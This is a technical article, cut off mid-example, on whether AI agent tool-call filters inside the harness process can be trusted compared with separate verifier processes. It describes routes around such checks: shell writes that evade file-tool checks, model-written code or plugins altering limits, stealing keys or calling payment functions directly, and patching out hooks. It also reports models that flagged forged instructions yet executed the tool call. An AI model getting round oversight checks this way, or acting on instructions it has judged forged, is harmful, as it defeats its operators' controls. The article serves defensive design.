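# Safety filters inside the tool-dispatch process and verifiers outside it

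## Tool calls, processes and what it means to trust a filter

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called the harness (or the host in some sources), that acts on the model's output. The model produces only text. The harness sends it a conversation, reads the reply and carries out the actions in it, such as opening a file, running a script or paying a bill. Each action is specified in a tool call, a structured message with the name of a tool and its arguments. Many harnesses check each tool call before acting on it, because models can make mistakes and text written by strangers can steer them.

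The simplest place for that check is inside the harness, as a function that runs just before the action. A check placed there is a filter. A verifier does the same work in a separate process from the code that performs the action. Given the same rule and the same call, the two return the same answer, but they differ in what it takes to disable them.

### From text to effect

For example, an agent might handle invoices for a small company using three tools. `read_file` returns the contents of a file, `run_python` runs a Python program that the model has written and returns its output, and `send_payment` transfers money through an outside payment provider. The company's one rule is that the harness, a Python program on the company's server, must refuse any payment above $500. At start-up, the harness reads this limit and the provider's access key, a secret that authorises transfers, from files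 into its memory.

Suppose the model has just read an invoice for $4,000. Its reply contains this request in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

```
{"name": "send_payment", "arguments": {"to": "Acme Ltd", "amount": 4000}}
```

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the division of labour at this point in one sentence: "The model never runs anything on its own." The application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the output back. Reduced to its core, the harness code looks like this:

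```
call = json.loads(reply)                                  # parse
args = call["arguments"]
if call["name"] == "send_payment" and args["amount"] > limit:   # check
    result = "refused: over the limit"
else:
    result = tools[call["name"]](**args)                  # dispatch
```

The first line turns text into a data structure. The `if` line is the filter, with `limit` set to 500. The last line is the dispatcher, the part of the harness that executes tool calls. It looks up the function by name and runs it with the arguments. For `send_payment`, that function opens a network connection to the provider and authenticates with the key, and the money moves once the provider accepts the request. The sample code in OpenAI's *Function calling* has the same structure but no filter. It parses the arguments, branches on the function's name and raises an error for a name it does not recognise.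 After the function runs, the harness adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating until a reply contains no tool calls.

Nothing in those lines executes the model's text. A reply containing a complete Python program, or the sentence "set the limit to 5,000", would still be a string of characters after parsing. The model's output is data, and it runs as code in the harness process only if something there executes it, for instance through a call to Python's `exec` function or a parser flaw that lets crafted input take control.

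Discussions of agent security often skip this step. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Ring-0 by Default* that whatever an agent's model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent. That is a fair description of the coding agents they studied, whose tools include a shell (a program that executes typed commands), but it depends on the agent's tools rather than its model. Without `run_python`, the output of the invoice agent's model can only select one of two functions and fill in its arguments.

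### Processes, accounts and the kernel

A process is a running program together with the memory and other resources the operating system has given it. POSIX, The Open Group's standard for Unix-like systems, defines a live process as an address space with one or more threads executing in it. A thread is a single flow of control, and the address space is the memory that code in the process can refer to. Under the standard, anything whose address one thread can determine is accessible to every thread in the process. In the invoice agent, the limit, the filter's own instructions and the provider's key all lie in memory that any code in the harness can reach, including imported libraries, and nothing inside the process isolates the filter from that code.

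A process cannot write directly to another process's private memory because it has no address that refers to that memory. The University of Washington's *Lecture* on virtual memory gives the example of two processes that each write to address 0x1000. The processor translates addresses separately for each process, so one write lands at physical address 0x80001000 and the other at 0x80002000. The kernel, the core of the operating system, sets up these translations and protects its own memory with the same mechanism. Harvard's *Kernel 2* explains that this protection is needed because a process able to modify kernel code could do anything that requires privilege.

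To reach a file, the network or another process, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Whether the kernel allows the request depends partly on the process's user account. Every process has user and group IDs, and a child process (one started by another process) normally inherits them from its parent.

The same IDs also control the official ways one process can access another. The Linux manual page *ptrace(2)* describes a system call for debuggers that lets one process examine and change another's memory. According to *Documenting ptrace access mode checking*, a text from the kernel developers' mailing list, the kernel always allows such access within a single process, but an ordinary caller needs user and group IDs that match the target's to access another process. Further checks can apply. A proposed addition to the kernel's *Documentation* notes that root,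 the administrator account, can use the debugging interfaces on any process unless a security module denies it. A verifier that runs under the harness's account is therefore less well protected than one with its own account.

### Trust boundaries and the trusted computing base

A trust boundary separates two sides so that one cannot alter the other except through a defined interface. There is a trust boundary between the model and the harness as long as the harness only parses what it receives, because the model can then affect the harness only through the tool-call format. There is one between two processes to the extent that the kernel isolates them. A function call within a single process does not cross a trust boundary, even if the filter is in a separate file.

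The model's context window, the text that the model reads at each step, does not qualify either. If the company only wrote the $500 rule into the agent's instructions, the model would receive the rule, the invoice and any command hidden in the invoice as one stream of text. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested whether a model's own suspicion can serve as a check. Some models stated that a claim was forged and executed the tool call anyway; in a fully logged re-run, 25 of 509 executions contained such a statement in the same response. Other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not execute the call once they had detected the forgery. Because this protection varies by model, a company that relied on it would have to check for it again whenever it changed models.

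The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, whether or not it is trustworthy. Suppose the claim is that the harness refuses every `send_payment` call above $500. With an in-process filter, the base contains the filter, the parser, the dispatcher, the Python interpreter, every library loaded into the harness, the kernel and the hardware. Even a library for formatting dates is included, because it shares the address space and a malicious release of it could change the limit. The model is not in the base, because the purpose of the filter is to enforce the limit regardless of which calls the model makes.

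Proofs still leave much that has to be trusted. *Agenra* (2026) is an authorization system with a core in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove properties of their code. Outside the core, *Agenra* still counts as trusted the Python code that translates and transports the calls, the declarations of where data came from, the judgments of its scanners, the behaviour of external tools and the human reviewers. The core can establish that an approval exists and has not been used before, but not that the reviewer was right to give it.

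### Anderson's three requirements

The usual standard for such checks comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a legitimate user might write programs to subvert the operating system. The study's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper proof, must run on every reference, and must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete.

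A tool-call check is tamper-proof only if everything it consults is too. An adversary must not be able to alter the comparison, the number 500, the file from which the harness loads that number, or the check's answer before it reaches the dispatcher. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, counts alteration by hand as well as by program, so a person with a text editor is as much a concern as hostile code.

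For the check to always run, every route to the effect must pass through it, so the agent's list of tools matters more here than the quality of the filter. The company's rule covers `send_payment`, but a program started through `run_python` can also open network connections, and if it obtains the provider's key, it can pay without a `send_payment` call for the filter to examine. *Kairos* (2026) makes the general point that monitors at the tool-dispatch layer cover only the actions that an agent declares. In experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li and colleagues found a case where access checks sat in individual tools and not in the process as a whole, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the shell. *AgentBouncer* (2026) moves the check down to the system calls that a tool makes while it runs, so it can block one harmful operation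 inside a script without blocking the rest.

Tools that the model's provider runs create a different gap. Anthropic executes web searches and some code on its own servers and usually finishes before the application receives the response, so a filter in the company's harness usually acts too late to stop them.

Anderson allowed some programs to run without the check, but those programs then become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse.

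The payment rule is small, a single comparison, but the analysis must cover everything that could make that comparison come out wrong: the parser, the code that decides whether an amount is in dollars or cents, and, in a shared address space, everything else in the process. Anderson's own example of the difficulty is GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. The hardware it ran on confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, even while working on a user's behalf, so the hardware check did not always run. The operating system itself could not qualify as the mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely.

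The same two objections apply to an in-process filter. If the filter alone is the mechanism, other code in the process can bypass it. If the mechanism is the whole harness, someone has to analyse all of it, including its libraries.

*Causality Laundering* (2026) claims all three properties for a recent design named ARM, a proxy that sits between the model's client and the server that offers the tools. ARM runs in a separate process from the model, its policy consists of four deterministic layers that a tester can examine one at a time, and every tool call passes through it because the assumed deployment has no other path. That last claim depends on how the machine is set up, and it would need a new argument if someone added a tool like `run_python` with open network access.

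### Four cases

Whether a check meets these requirements depends on who might interfere with it. Four cases cover the range from least control to most.

In case 1 the untrusted party is a model that only emits tool calls, and the company has switched off `run_python`. A supplier's invoice contains a line telling the reader to pay $4,000 at once. `read_file` brings the line into the model's context, and the model emits the call shown earlier. The harness receives only data from the model. Anderson's study considered a similar case, users who can submit queries or transactions but cannot write programs, and judged their threat "reduced but unfortunately not eliminated", because they can still look for flaws by entering false parameters and unexpected commands. A developer can reduce the threat further by limiting which arguments the model fills in. OpenAI advises against having it fill in arguments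 that the application already knows, so the invoice agent could take the recipient's account from the company's own records and have the model supply only an invoice number.

In case 2, model-written code runs in a child process under the same user account. `run_python` is on, and the harness starts a new Python interpreter for each program. The child has its own address space, so assigning to `limit` there doesn't change the harness's copy. But the child also has the account's permissions, so unless the company has arranged otherwise, it can read the file with the provider's key and overwrite the file the harness loads its limit from when it next starts.

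In case 3, untrusted code runs inside the harness process. The company installs a third-party plugin that converts currencies, and the harness imports it. The plugin's code can then access the filter, the limit and the key. The same thing happens if a programmer implements `run_python` with `exec` instead of a child process. Model-written text then runs as code in the harness, and the agent has moved from case 2 to case 3 without any change its users would notice.

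In case 4, the operator controls the machine and may be dishonest. Suppose the company buys the agent as a service, and the operator promises that the $500 limit is in force. The operator can edit the filter, restart the harness without it or, as root, alter the memory of the running process. Anderson's concept was not meant for this case, because it assumes that the system is physically protected, its users are reliably identified and its hardware works. The company receives only the operator's word and whatever records the operator's machine produces, signed or not.

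### Decision and enforcement

The comparison in the harness code above is a decision point, the component that decides whether to allow an action. The branch that leaves the payment function uncalled is an enforcement point, the component that makes the action happen or not happen. They are easy to mistake for one mechanism because the comparison and the payment are only two lines apart. Anderson's second volume already lists decision and enforcement as separate requirements: an authorization mechanism, which represents what each user may do, and controlled execution, which limits running programs to those permissions.

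Decision and enforcement can happen in different places. In *Agenra*, Python forwards each call to the Lean core, which compares it with the state of the task and deducts any quota or approval before the tool runs. The Python side has to stay in the trusted computing base because a proof about the core doesn't cover calls that never reach it. ARM does both in one proxy, which evaluates each call and forwards it to the tool server only if all four layers have passed it.

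If the invoice agent's company moves the comparison into a separate verifier but leaves the provider's key in the harness, the new process boundary can protect the comparison and the number 500, but the currency plugin can still use the key to pay without going through the verifier.

So the company has to say what it wants to rely on. "The harness refuses every `send_payment` call above $500" is a modest claim, and a short, correct filter can support it against a model that only emits tool calls. "No payment above $500 leaves the account" is a broader claim, because it also covers `run_python`, the plugin and every other route to the provider. A customer who wants to establish afterwards that no such payment left needs evidence that holds up even if the operator lies. A filter can be adequate for one of these purposes and useless for another, so anyone who claims to trust a filter has to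 specify what they trust it to guarantee and against whom.

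## How an in-process filter works and what it can guarantee

Many developers build their harness on an agent framework, a library that already contains the loop of model call, parsing and dispatch, and add a filter where the framework allows one. The filter usually takes one of three forms. A hook is a function that the developer registers and the framework calls at a fixed point, such as just before each tool runs. Middleware is a chain of functions that ends at the tool, and each function either passes the call on or returns early. A wrapper replaces an existing function under the same name, checks the arguments and then calls the original.

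A hook only returns a decision, and the framework's own code must enforce a refusal by skipping the tool. Middleware and wrappers decide and enforce in the same function, blocking an action by not making the next call. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of coding agents, lists permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and human approval among the controls a harness may apply before a tool runs.

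### The payment rule as a wrapper

For the invoice agent, a wrapper around the dispatcher could look like this:

```
def guarded_call(call):
    try:
        tool = registry[call["name"]]                     # unknown name: error
        args = validate(tool.schema, call["arguments"])   # returns a fresh copy
        if tool.name == "send_payment":
            if not (0 < args["amount"] <= limit):
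                return "refused: amount not allowed"
    except Exception:
        return "refused: the check failed"                # fail closed
    return tool.run(**args)
```

The `validate` function compares the arguments with the types that the tool declares and returns a new object containing only the declared fields. The tool runs with that object, so code that holds a reference to the original cannot change the arguments between the check and the payment. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that disclose private context through tool arguments, works similarly. It rejects unknown tools and undeclared arguments and forwards only the argument object on which it has enforced its rules.

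The condition states what the harness may pay rather than what it must refuse, which matters for odd values such as `NaN` ("not a number"). Python's JSON parser accepts this token, and ordering comparisons between it and 500 are always false. The rule "refuse if the amount is greater than the limit" would therefore let `NaN` through, while "allow only if the amount is at most the limit" refuses it.

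An error inside the check, such as a missing amount, also ends in a refusal. Without the `except` line, a harness that logged filter errors and carried on would make the payment. The call to `tool.run` comes after the `try` block so that errors from the tool itself are not reported as refusals. If the call were inside the block and the connection broke after the provider had accepted a payment, the harness would report a refusal to the model, and the model might well try again.

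A filter in this position examines a description of an action, and the description can be incomplete. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) compares checks on the model's response, checks in the harness before dispatch, and restrictions that a sandbox applies when the tool attempts an access. Its harness checked the text of the path to refuse writes to protected files. Writes that used another name for the same file passed this check, so only the sandbox could still block them. The gap between description and action is narrow for `send_payment`, because the function sends the provider the exact number in `amount`, but wide for `run_python`, whose only argument is the text of a program.

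### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

In April, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), a collection of open-source packages for controlling agents. Its policy engine, Agent OS, checks each tool call against a set of rules before the tool runs. The toolkit attaches to agent frameworks through the openings described above. Microsoft (2026) plugs it into the middleware of its Agent Framework. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an adapter that uses a handler in Strands, an agent framework from Amazon Web Services.

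A walkthrough in *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026) describes an example agent that may not write data, may make at most 100 calls a minute, and needs two human approvals within 30 minutes for any action whose name begins with `delete_`. The engine combines configurable patterns with a classifier that estimates a call's purpose, such as destroying data. The rules are in configuration files, and mosiddi warns that users must review and adapt the samples before using them in production.

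Much of the toolkit's vocabulary comes from operating systems. The policy engine is a "kernel", a stop command is called SIGKILL, and agents run in "rings" numbered 0 to 3, after a processor's privilege levels. mosiddi likens an agent attempting an operation above its ring to an ordinary program trying to access kernel memory. The comparison is limited because a processor enforces its privilege levels on everything a program does, while AGT enforces its rings only on the calls that reach it.

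In *Agent OS*, the package description, Microsoft openly classes the product as Python middleware rather than isolation by the operating system's kernel. It states that "Agents run in the same process" and advises users to run agents in containers for true isolation. Microsoft's *Architecture*, which covers version 4.0.0, states that "The enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter" and notes that the Python frameworks LangChain, AutoGen, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK have the same boundary. This boundary holds against text the model produces but not against an imported plugin.

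For high-security deployments, Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container, with the middleware inside. A container is a group of processes whose access to the machine's files, network and other processes is restricted by the kernel. It limits the damage a compromised agent can do outside the container, but it doesn't isolate the filter from the agent's code, because both still run in the same process. mosiddi also describes a deployment that puts the policy engine in a neighbouring container, which makes it a verifier because it runs outside the agent's process.

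#### Defaults and configuration

According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, AGT denies the action if an error occurs during policy evaluation (it fails closed), but by default it allows every call if no policy is loaded. Microsoft gives the example of a developer who adds the package to an agent and forgets the policy files. The dashboard then shows the status "governed" while no rule is in force. In the invoice company, that mistake would let the $4,000 payment out without an attacker touching the filter.

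Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists two more configurations with a similar result. One is permissive mode, which allows all actions by default and which Microsoft recommends only for development and testing. The other is tool aliasing. Rules may identify tools by name, so a rule written for `send_payment` doesn't cover a payment function registered as `transfer_funds`. Microsoft credits an outside red-team analysis by Periculo with identifying these risks.

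The toolkit's remedy is strict mode, which denies any action that no rule explicitly allows. It covers both the empty rule set and the alias, because no allow rule matches the call in either case. Microsoft also provides commands that list the policies an installation has loaded, and says it is working on a start-up warning. A company that uses the toolkit for payments has good reason to turn on strict mode and then test it with a call that the filter should refuse.

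Even a well-configured policy judges each action separately. If the rules permit both `read_database` and `send_slack_message`, an agent can read the customer list and post it to a public channel. Users can cap the number of tool calls, and Microsoft plans to add policies that evaluate sequences of actions.

#### The Agent Control Specification

Version 5.0 of the toolkit takes its policy layer from the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which Microsoft designed so that one policy file could work across frameworks. ACS defines eight points at which a harness can request a verdict: start-up, shutdown, the user's input, the final output, and before and after each model call and tool call. With every request, the harness sends a JSON snapshot that can include the user's role, earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of data the agent has read. ACS returns allow, warn, deny or escalate.

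Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* defines ACS as the decision point and the harness as the enforcement point. ACS fails closed if the evaluation goes wrong. It also keeps no state between requests, so a rule about the day's total payments can work only if the harness reports the earlier payments accurately. Microsoft's Python and Node packages both load the same compiled core into the harness's address space, alongside everything else there.

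### AEGIS and AWS's Strands hooks

Other designs intercept tool calls in the harness but get the decision from a service. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall for tool calls that a developer installs with two lines of Python. The package patches the client libraries that the harness uses to communicate with the model, replacing some of their functions at run time. When a response contains a tool call, the replacement code pauses the agent, sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway and waits for a decision. The gateway allows the call, blocks it or holds it for up to five minutes for a human to review.

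The gateway collects the text strings in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares them with 22 patterns for known attacks and leaks. It then validates the call against policies in JSON Schema, a notation for the permitted shape of a JSON document. The $500 rule would have to go into such a policy, because the amount is a number and the pattern scan covers only strings. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues assembled from known techniques. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, and all six were database queries with a legitimate "or" condition. The perfect score is weak evidence about new kinds of attack, because the system has patterns for the documented categories tested. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that unseen variants may get through.

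Yuan and colleagues assume the patched library and the gateway are trusted, and exclude attacks that bypass the library. This is a large exclusion for an in-process component. For example, if the currency plugin called the payment function directly, no model response would arrive and the gateway would receive no request.

The sample code in AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* registers a hook, a callback for the event that Strands raises before a tool call. The callback sends the tool's parameters to Bedrock Guardrails, a remote content-checking service. If the service flags them, the callback sets the `cancel_tool` field and Strands does not run the tool.

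The sample sends only string parameters to the service, so it would submit the name "Acme Ltd" but not the amount of 4,000. This is reasonable for a service that looks for personal data and forbidden content, but it means that the sample alone cannot enforce the payment limit. AWS suggests adding local checks such as schema validation, which could enforce it. The code also does not handle failed requests to the service, so the result of an outage depends on how Strands treats an error in a callback.

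### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Even a filter that nobody interferes with can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Fred Schneider analysed which ones in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), using a model called a security automaton. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) summarises his result as showing that security automata characterise the safety properties a monitor can enforce by watching an execution.

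A safety property, in this technical sense, is a rule whose violations all happen at a definite step. Write a run of the agent as a sequence of actions σ, the first i of them as σ[1..i], and the set of runs that obey the rule as P. The rule is a safety property if

σ ∉ P  ⟹  for some i, σ[1..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ.

In words, every run that breaks the rule reaches a point after which no continuation can make it good again. A monitor that can only stop runs needs this condition because it must decide from the run so far. If a bad run never reached such a point, the monitor would never have grounds for stopping it.

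In its simplest form, a security automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each permitted combination of state and action. Before each action a, the monitor looks up δ(q, a), where q is the current state. If a next state exists, the monitor moves to it and lets the action proceed. Otherwise, it stops the run.

The $500 rule needs no memory, which is also its weakness. Eight payments of $500 each obey the rule and pay the $4,000 invoice in full. Suppose the company adds a daily limit of $2,000. The state is now s, the total paid so far that day, and

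δ(s, pay x) = s + x,  if 0 < x ≤ 500 and s + x ≤ 2,000.

For any other payment δ is undefined. Four payments of $500 bring the state from 0 to 2,000, and a fifth has no transition.

Whether such a counter works depends on when it is updated and how it handles concurrent calls. *Agenra*, the authorization system with the core in Lean, deducts from a quota before the tool runs and does not restore the amount if the tool fails. That order suits payments, because after a lost connection the harness may be unable to determine whether the money moved. *Agenra*'s formal results assume one call at a time. If two concurrent $500 calls both read a total of $1,500 before either updates it, both pass and the day's total reaches $2,500.

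Some reasonable requirements are not safety properties. One example is "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice", because the agent could always still pay later. With a deadline, the violation happens at a definite time, but a filter still cannot enforce the rule by refusing actions, because the violation is the agent's failure to pay.

Secrecy is harder to enforce in another way. A message reveals nothing about a confidential file if the message would have been the same had the file been different. Checking this requires comparing two runs, and a monitor observes only one. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent from sending any message outside after it has read the file. This rule is a safety property, but it also blocks harmless messages.

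### FORGE and the case for checking at the tool boundary

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE to make such substitutes less crude. It belongs to a tradition of inlined reference monitors, which rewrite a program so that checks run alongside its own code. FORGE puts its checks at the agent's tool boundary instead of inside an application's compiled code or the kernel, because its policies refer to model calls, messages between agents and tool dispatches, and these events exist as distinct objects in the harness.

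An agent's actions are hard to recognise at lower levels of the system. If the invoice agent pays over an encrypted connection, a monitor at the system-call level can observe a connection to the provider's address and some encrypted bytes, but not the amount or the recipient. *AgentBouncer* mediates system calls but adds higher-level context. A fixed profile supplies task-independent rules, and a language model judges whether an access is necessary and safe, given the task and the tool call behind it.

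FORGE works from a graph of events. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge runs from one event to another that may depend on it. Palumbo and colleagues use the example of an agent that has to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, reads a sensitive file and attempts an email to an external address. FORGE's rule for this is one line of Datalog, a logic language for querying databases:

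```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

It denies an action that sends data outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Other rules pass the labels `Tainted` and `HasSecret` along the edges of the graph, so an email inherits them even when it is several steps away from the two files.

When the agent attempts an action, a wrapper in the harness suspends the call. FORGE identifies the message that led to the action and waits until the policy engine has received all the events that message depends on. It then gathers facts about the action, the user's verified identity and the relevant part of the graph, and evaluates the rules. Any denial blocks the action. Without a denial, the action proceeds if at least one rule permits it. If no rule permits or denies it, the deployer's chosen default applies, so here too an incomplete policy can leave an agent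 unrestrained. After a denial, the model receives an explanation and can try something else.

The invoice company could use the same method for a rule that its original filter cannot express: pay only accounts that came from the company's own records, never an account number found in an invoice. A call that follows this rule might look identical to one that breaks it, but the two differ in provenance, meaning where the data came from.

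Palumbo and colleagues have some evidence that this extra information helps. They ran an agent based on GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain text meant to redirect the agent. All the runs compared here also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No further defence | 14.1% | 83.7% |
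| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The information-flow policy blocks consequential calls once untrusted content has entered the context. The provenance policy instead checks where each argument came from and whether the user asked for the effect. It gave almost the same protection and let the agent finish nearly twice as many ordinary tasks, though still far fewer than with no policy.

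The best reason to run a check in the harness process is that it has access to a call's arguments as typed values, before they are encrypted or converted into system calls. It also has access to the conversation, the earlier tool calls and the record of which document supplied which value. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* takes a call's permitted destination from the tool's registration and its purpose from the active task, so a destination or label that the model made up cannot change the monitor's decision. An in-process check is also convenient to set up. AGT's smallest installation imports the package, creates an evaluator and loads a folder of policies, with no second service to run, secure and keep available.

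A separate verifier can also use all this information, but only if the harness sends it. FORGE combines both approaches. Its wrappers run in the harness, while its policy engine is a service that verifies the user's credentials itself, so the harness cannot supply a false identity.

The guarantee Palumbo and colleagues give applies only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the facts supplied to the policy describe events and identities accurately. To meet the first condition, FORGE wraps the tool dispatchers of several frameworks and two common Python libraries for web requests, `httpx` and `requests`, so that a tool cannot avoid the monitor merely by using either library. FORGE does not intercept code that writes directly to a network socket, so the guarantee does not cover it.

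### What a shared address space exposes

Both conditions depend on ordinary objects in the harness's memory, within reach of every library it imports.

| In the harness's memory | What happens to the $500 rule if other code interferes |
|---|---|
| Rule objects: the limit, the loaded policies, the strict or permissive setting | The filter runs and gives the wrong answer |
| The reference to the check: the list of hooks, or the name that points to the wrapper | The dispatcher runs tools without consulting the filter |
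| The tool functions | Other code calls `send_payment` directly, and no tool call exists for the filter to examine |
| The arguments, between check and use | The harness pays a different amount from the one it checked |
| Session state: running totals, approvals, provenance labels | The filter applies the right rule to false facts |
| Credentials: the payment provider's key | Other code pays without the tool, and a copy of the key still works after the harness stops |
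| Signing keys, if the harness holds any | Other code can sign verdicts that the filter never gave |

The entries need different kinds of protection. Making the rule objects unchangeable would stop other code from altering them, but it would not protect the key, which other code only has to read. Hiding the key would not help if that code could still call the payment function, which uses the key on its behalf. A filter can fail in any of these ways even if its own code is correct.

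Replacing a function at run time is a normal technique in Python. AEGIS installs itself by patching client libraries, and FORGE by wrapping dispatchers. Another package can use the same technique to remove a security check, perhaps by accident. If a logging library later replaces the patched function with one that does not call it, the check stops running and no error appears.

Credentials can make the rest of the filter irrelevant. Microsoft acknowledges that AGT does not track which keys and tokens an agent holds or revoke them when the agent moves to another task. In its example, an agent receives an email token for one task and still has it during the next, when an attacker gains control. The invoice agent keeps the provider's key in memory from start-up, even during the hours when it only reads files.

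### The four cases

In case 1, where the model only emits tool calls, the filter can be tamper-proof against the model. Of the objects in the table, the model can access only the arguments, and it loses access to them once the harness has received them. This protection depends on which tools the model has. If the company added a `write_file` tool that could reach the policy folder, the model could change the rules without running any code.

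Whether the check always runs then depends on configuration. The rules have to be loaded, the default has to be refusal, and every tool has to go through the same dispatcher. The harness as a whole is still too large to analyze completely, but a reviewer can at least assume that its libraries are not hostile and concentrate on how they handle hostile data.

In case 2, where model-written code runs in a child process under the same account, the filter is tamper-proof only if the machine's settings make it so. The child may have access to the debugging interfaces and the policy files on disk, and the filter's code cannot block that access.

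The filter more clearly fails the requirement that the check always run, because it examines the `run_python` call but not what the program then does. The program can make a payment without going through the payment rule, so the rule's small size helps little. Patches and wrappers don't affect the program either, because they exist only in the memory of the process that installed them, and a new interpreter loads the original libraries. A filter can search the program's text for suspicious patterns, but it cannot in general predict what an arbitrary program will do.

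In case 3 the untrusted code is inside the harness, with access to everything in the table, and none of the three requirements holds.

A mathematical proof does not change this. *Agenra* accepts certain requests only from code that holds a particular Python object. This is effective against a model because a model can produce only text, not object references. But *Agenra* states that the scheme "does not isolate arbitrary Python code", and its results hold only if the monitor and the dispatch path are protected. Palumbo and colleagues exclude policies that authorise actions able to modify the policy or the state of the process. Neither project claims to withstand a hostile plugin. A developer who wants to keep the filter in the harness in case 3 must therefore create a boundary inside the process, for example with a language sandbox or memory protection.

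In case 4 the customer cannot verify any of the requirements, because the operator decides what runs. A dishonest operator could run AGT without policies and show the customer the same "governed" dashboard that an honest operator might show with the $500 rule in force. Even an unaltered audit log would not settle the matter. According to Microsoft, the log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, not whether the action succeeded.

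## Protecting the filter inside a shared process

The company could protect the filter from the currency plugin by moving the filter to another process or by trying to create a boundary inside the harness. Such a boundary can come from the language runtime, the way a compiler produces the plugin's machine code, or the processor.

### Language runtimes

Python's audit hooks look suitable for protecting the filter. An audit hook is a function that the interpreter calls on certain events, such as importing a module, opening a file, contacting a network address or compiling text into code. The hook receives the event's name and arguments and can stop the operation by raising an exception. Once a program has added a hook, the interface offers no way to remove it.

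*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) proposed the hooks mainly for logging and explained why they are not a sandbox, an environment that confines untrusted code. People have tried many times to sandbox CPython, the standard Python interpreter, but according to Dower "each past attempt has failed". Sandboxing is difficult because Python itself needs the dangerous features. For instance, it must be able to compile text into bytecode to import modules from source files, and untrusted code has too many indirect ways to reach that ability.

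The hooks also miss much of what matters to a payment filter. Dower's suggested events cover changes to types but not assignments to ordinary variables, so the plugin could set `limit` to 5,000 without triggering a hook. Ordinary function calls raise no event either. If the plugin called `send_payment` directly, a hook could observe the resulting network connection, but that event contains only the socket and the address, not the amount. In 2021, the builders of a hacking contest used audit hooks as a sandbox, which led to several vulnerability reports to Python's security team. vstinner (2021), a Python core developer, replied that the design explicitly excludes this use.

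Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a `vm` module that gives code its own global object. The harness's global variables are not available to this code under their usual names, but the code still runs in the harness's process. If the harness passes it an object, the code may be able to use that object to reach others in the harness's memory. Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* warns against running untrusted code with the module. Earlier documentation used the word "sandbox" for these separate environments but added that the word implied no security guarantee.

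Java's designers tried harder than most to protect a filter inside a shared process. From its first release, Java had a Security Manager, which library code consulted before opening a file or a network connection. The Security Manager allowed these operations for local code and rejected them for applets, small programs that a browser downloaded and ran. Java 1.2 replaced this division with separate permissions for each body of code. The Security Manager then allowed an operation only if all the code in the chain of calls leading to it had the required permission.

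Such a check runs every time only if every method that reaches a protected resource makes it. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley (2024) counted over 1,000 Java methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges to keep working. Maintainers had to review every change to these methods. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) deprecated the Security Manager, and version 24 of the Java Development Kit disabled it permanently.

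The effort of maintaining the Security Manager and its lack of use explain much of that decision. Few applications enabled it, and most of those granted all permissions to all their code. Its retirement is so weaker evidence against language sandboxes than Python's record is. But Mullan and Buckley also discuss programs that used the Security Manager only to intercept library calls, which is close to what a tool filter does. They write that truly malicious code has "innumerable ways to bypass" that interception, and they recommend containers and operating-system mechanisms for sandboxing.

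Microsoft's .NET Framework had a similar system, Code Access Security (CAS), which gave parts of one application different levels of trust. All fully trusted code had permission to switch CAS off for the whole process with a single line, according to an old Microsoft magazine column. Microsoft no longer treats CAS as a security boundary because code can gain extra privileges in too many cases. According to Microsoft's *SYSLIB0003*, the company no longer issues security fixes for CAS and directs developers to operating system boundaries instead.

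### Software fault isolation

Another approach is to restrict what the plugin's machine code can do. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993), Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues isolated modules that call one another so often that switching between processes would slow the program too much. They gave each untrusted module its own region of the program's address space, called a fault domain, and rewrote the module's machine code so it could not write or jump outside that region.

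The method relies on all addresses in a region having the same upper bits. Suppose the plugin's data occupies the 16 MiB from 0x20000000 to 0x20FFFFFF. In these hexadecimal addresses, the first two digits after `0x` identify the region and the other six give a position within it. Before every write, the rewritten code clears the first two digits and sets them to 20:

```
safe = (address AND 0x00FFFFFF) OR 0x20000000
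store the value at safe
```

A write to 0x20004560, which is inside the region, goes to the same address as before. Now suppose the harness keeps its limit at 0x7A001230 and the plugin tries to write 5,000 there:

```
0x7A001230 AND 0x00FFFFFF = 0x00001230
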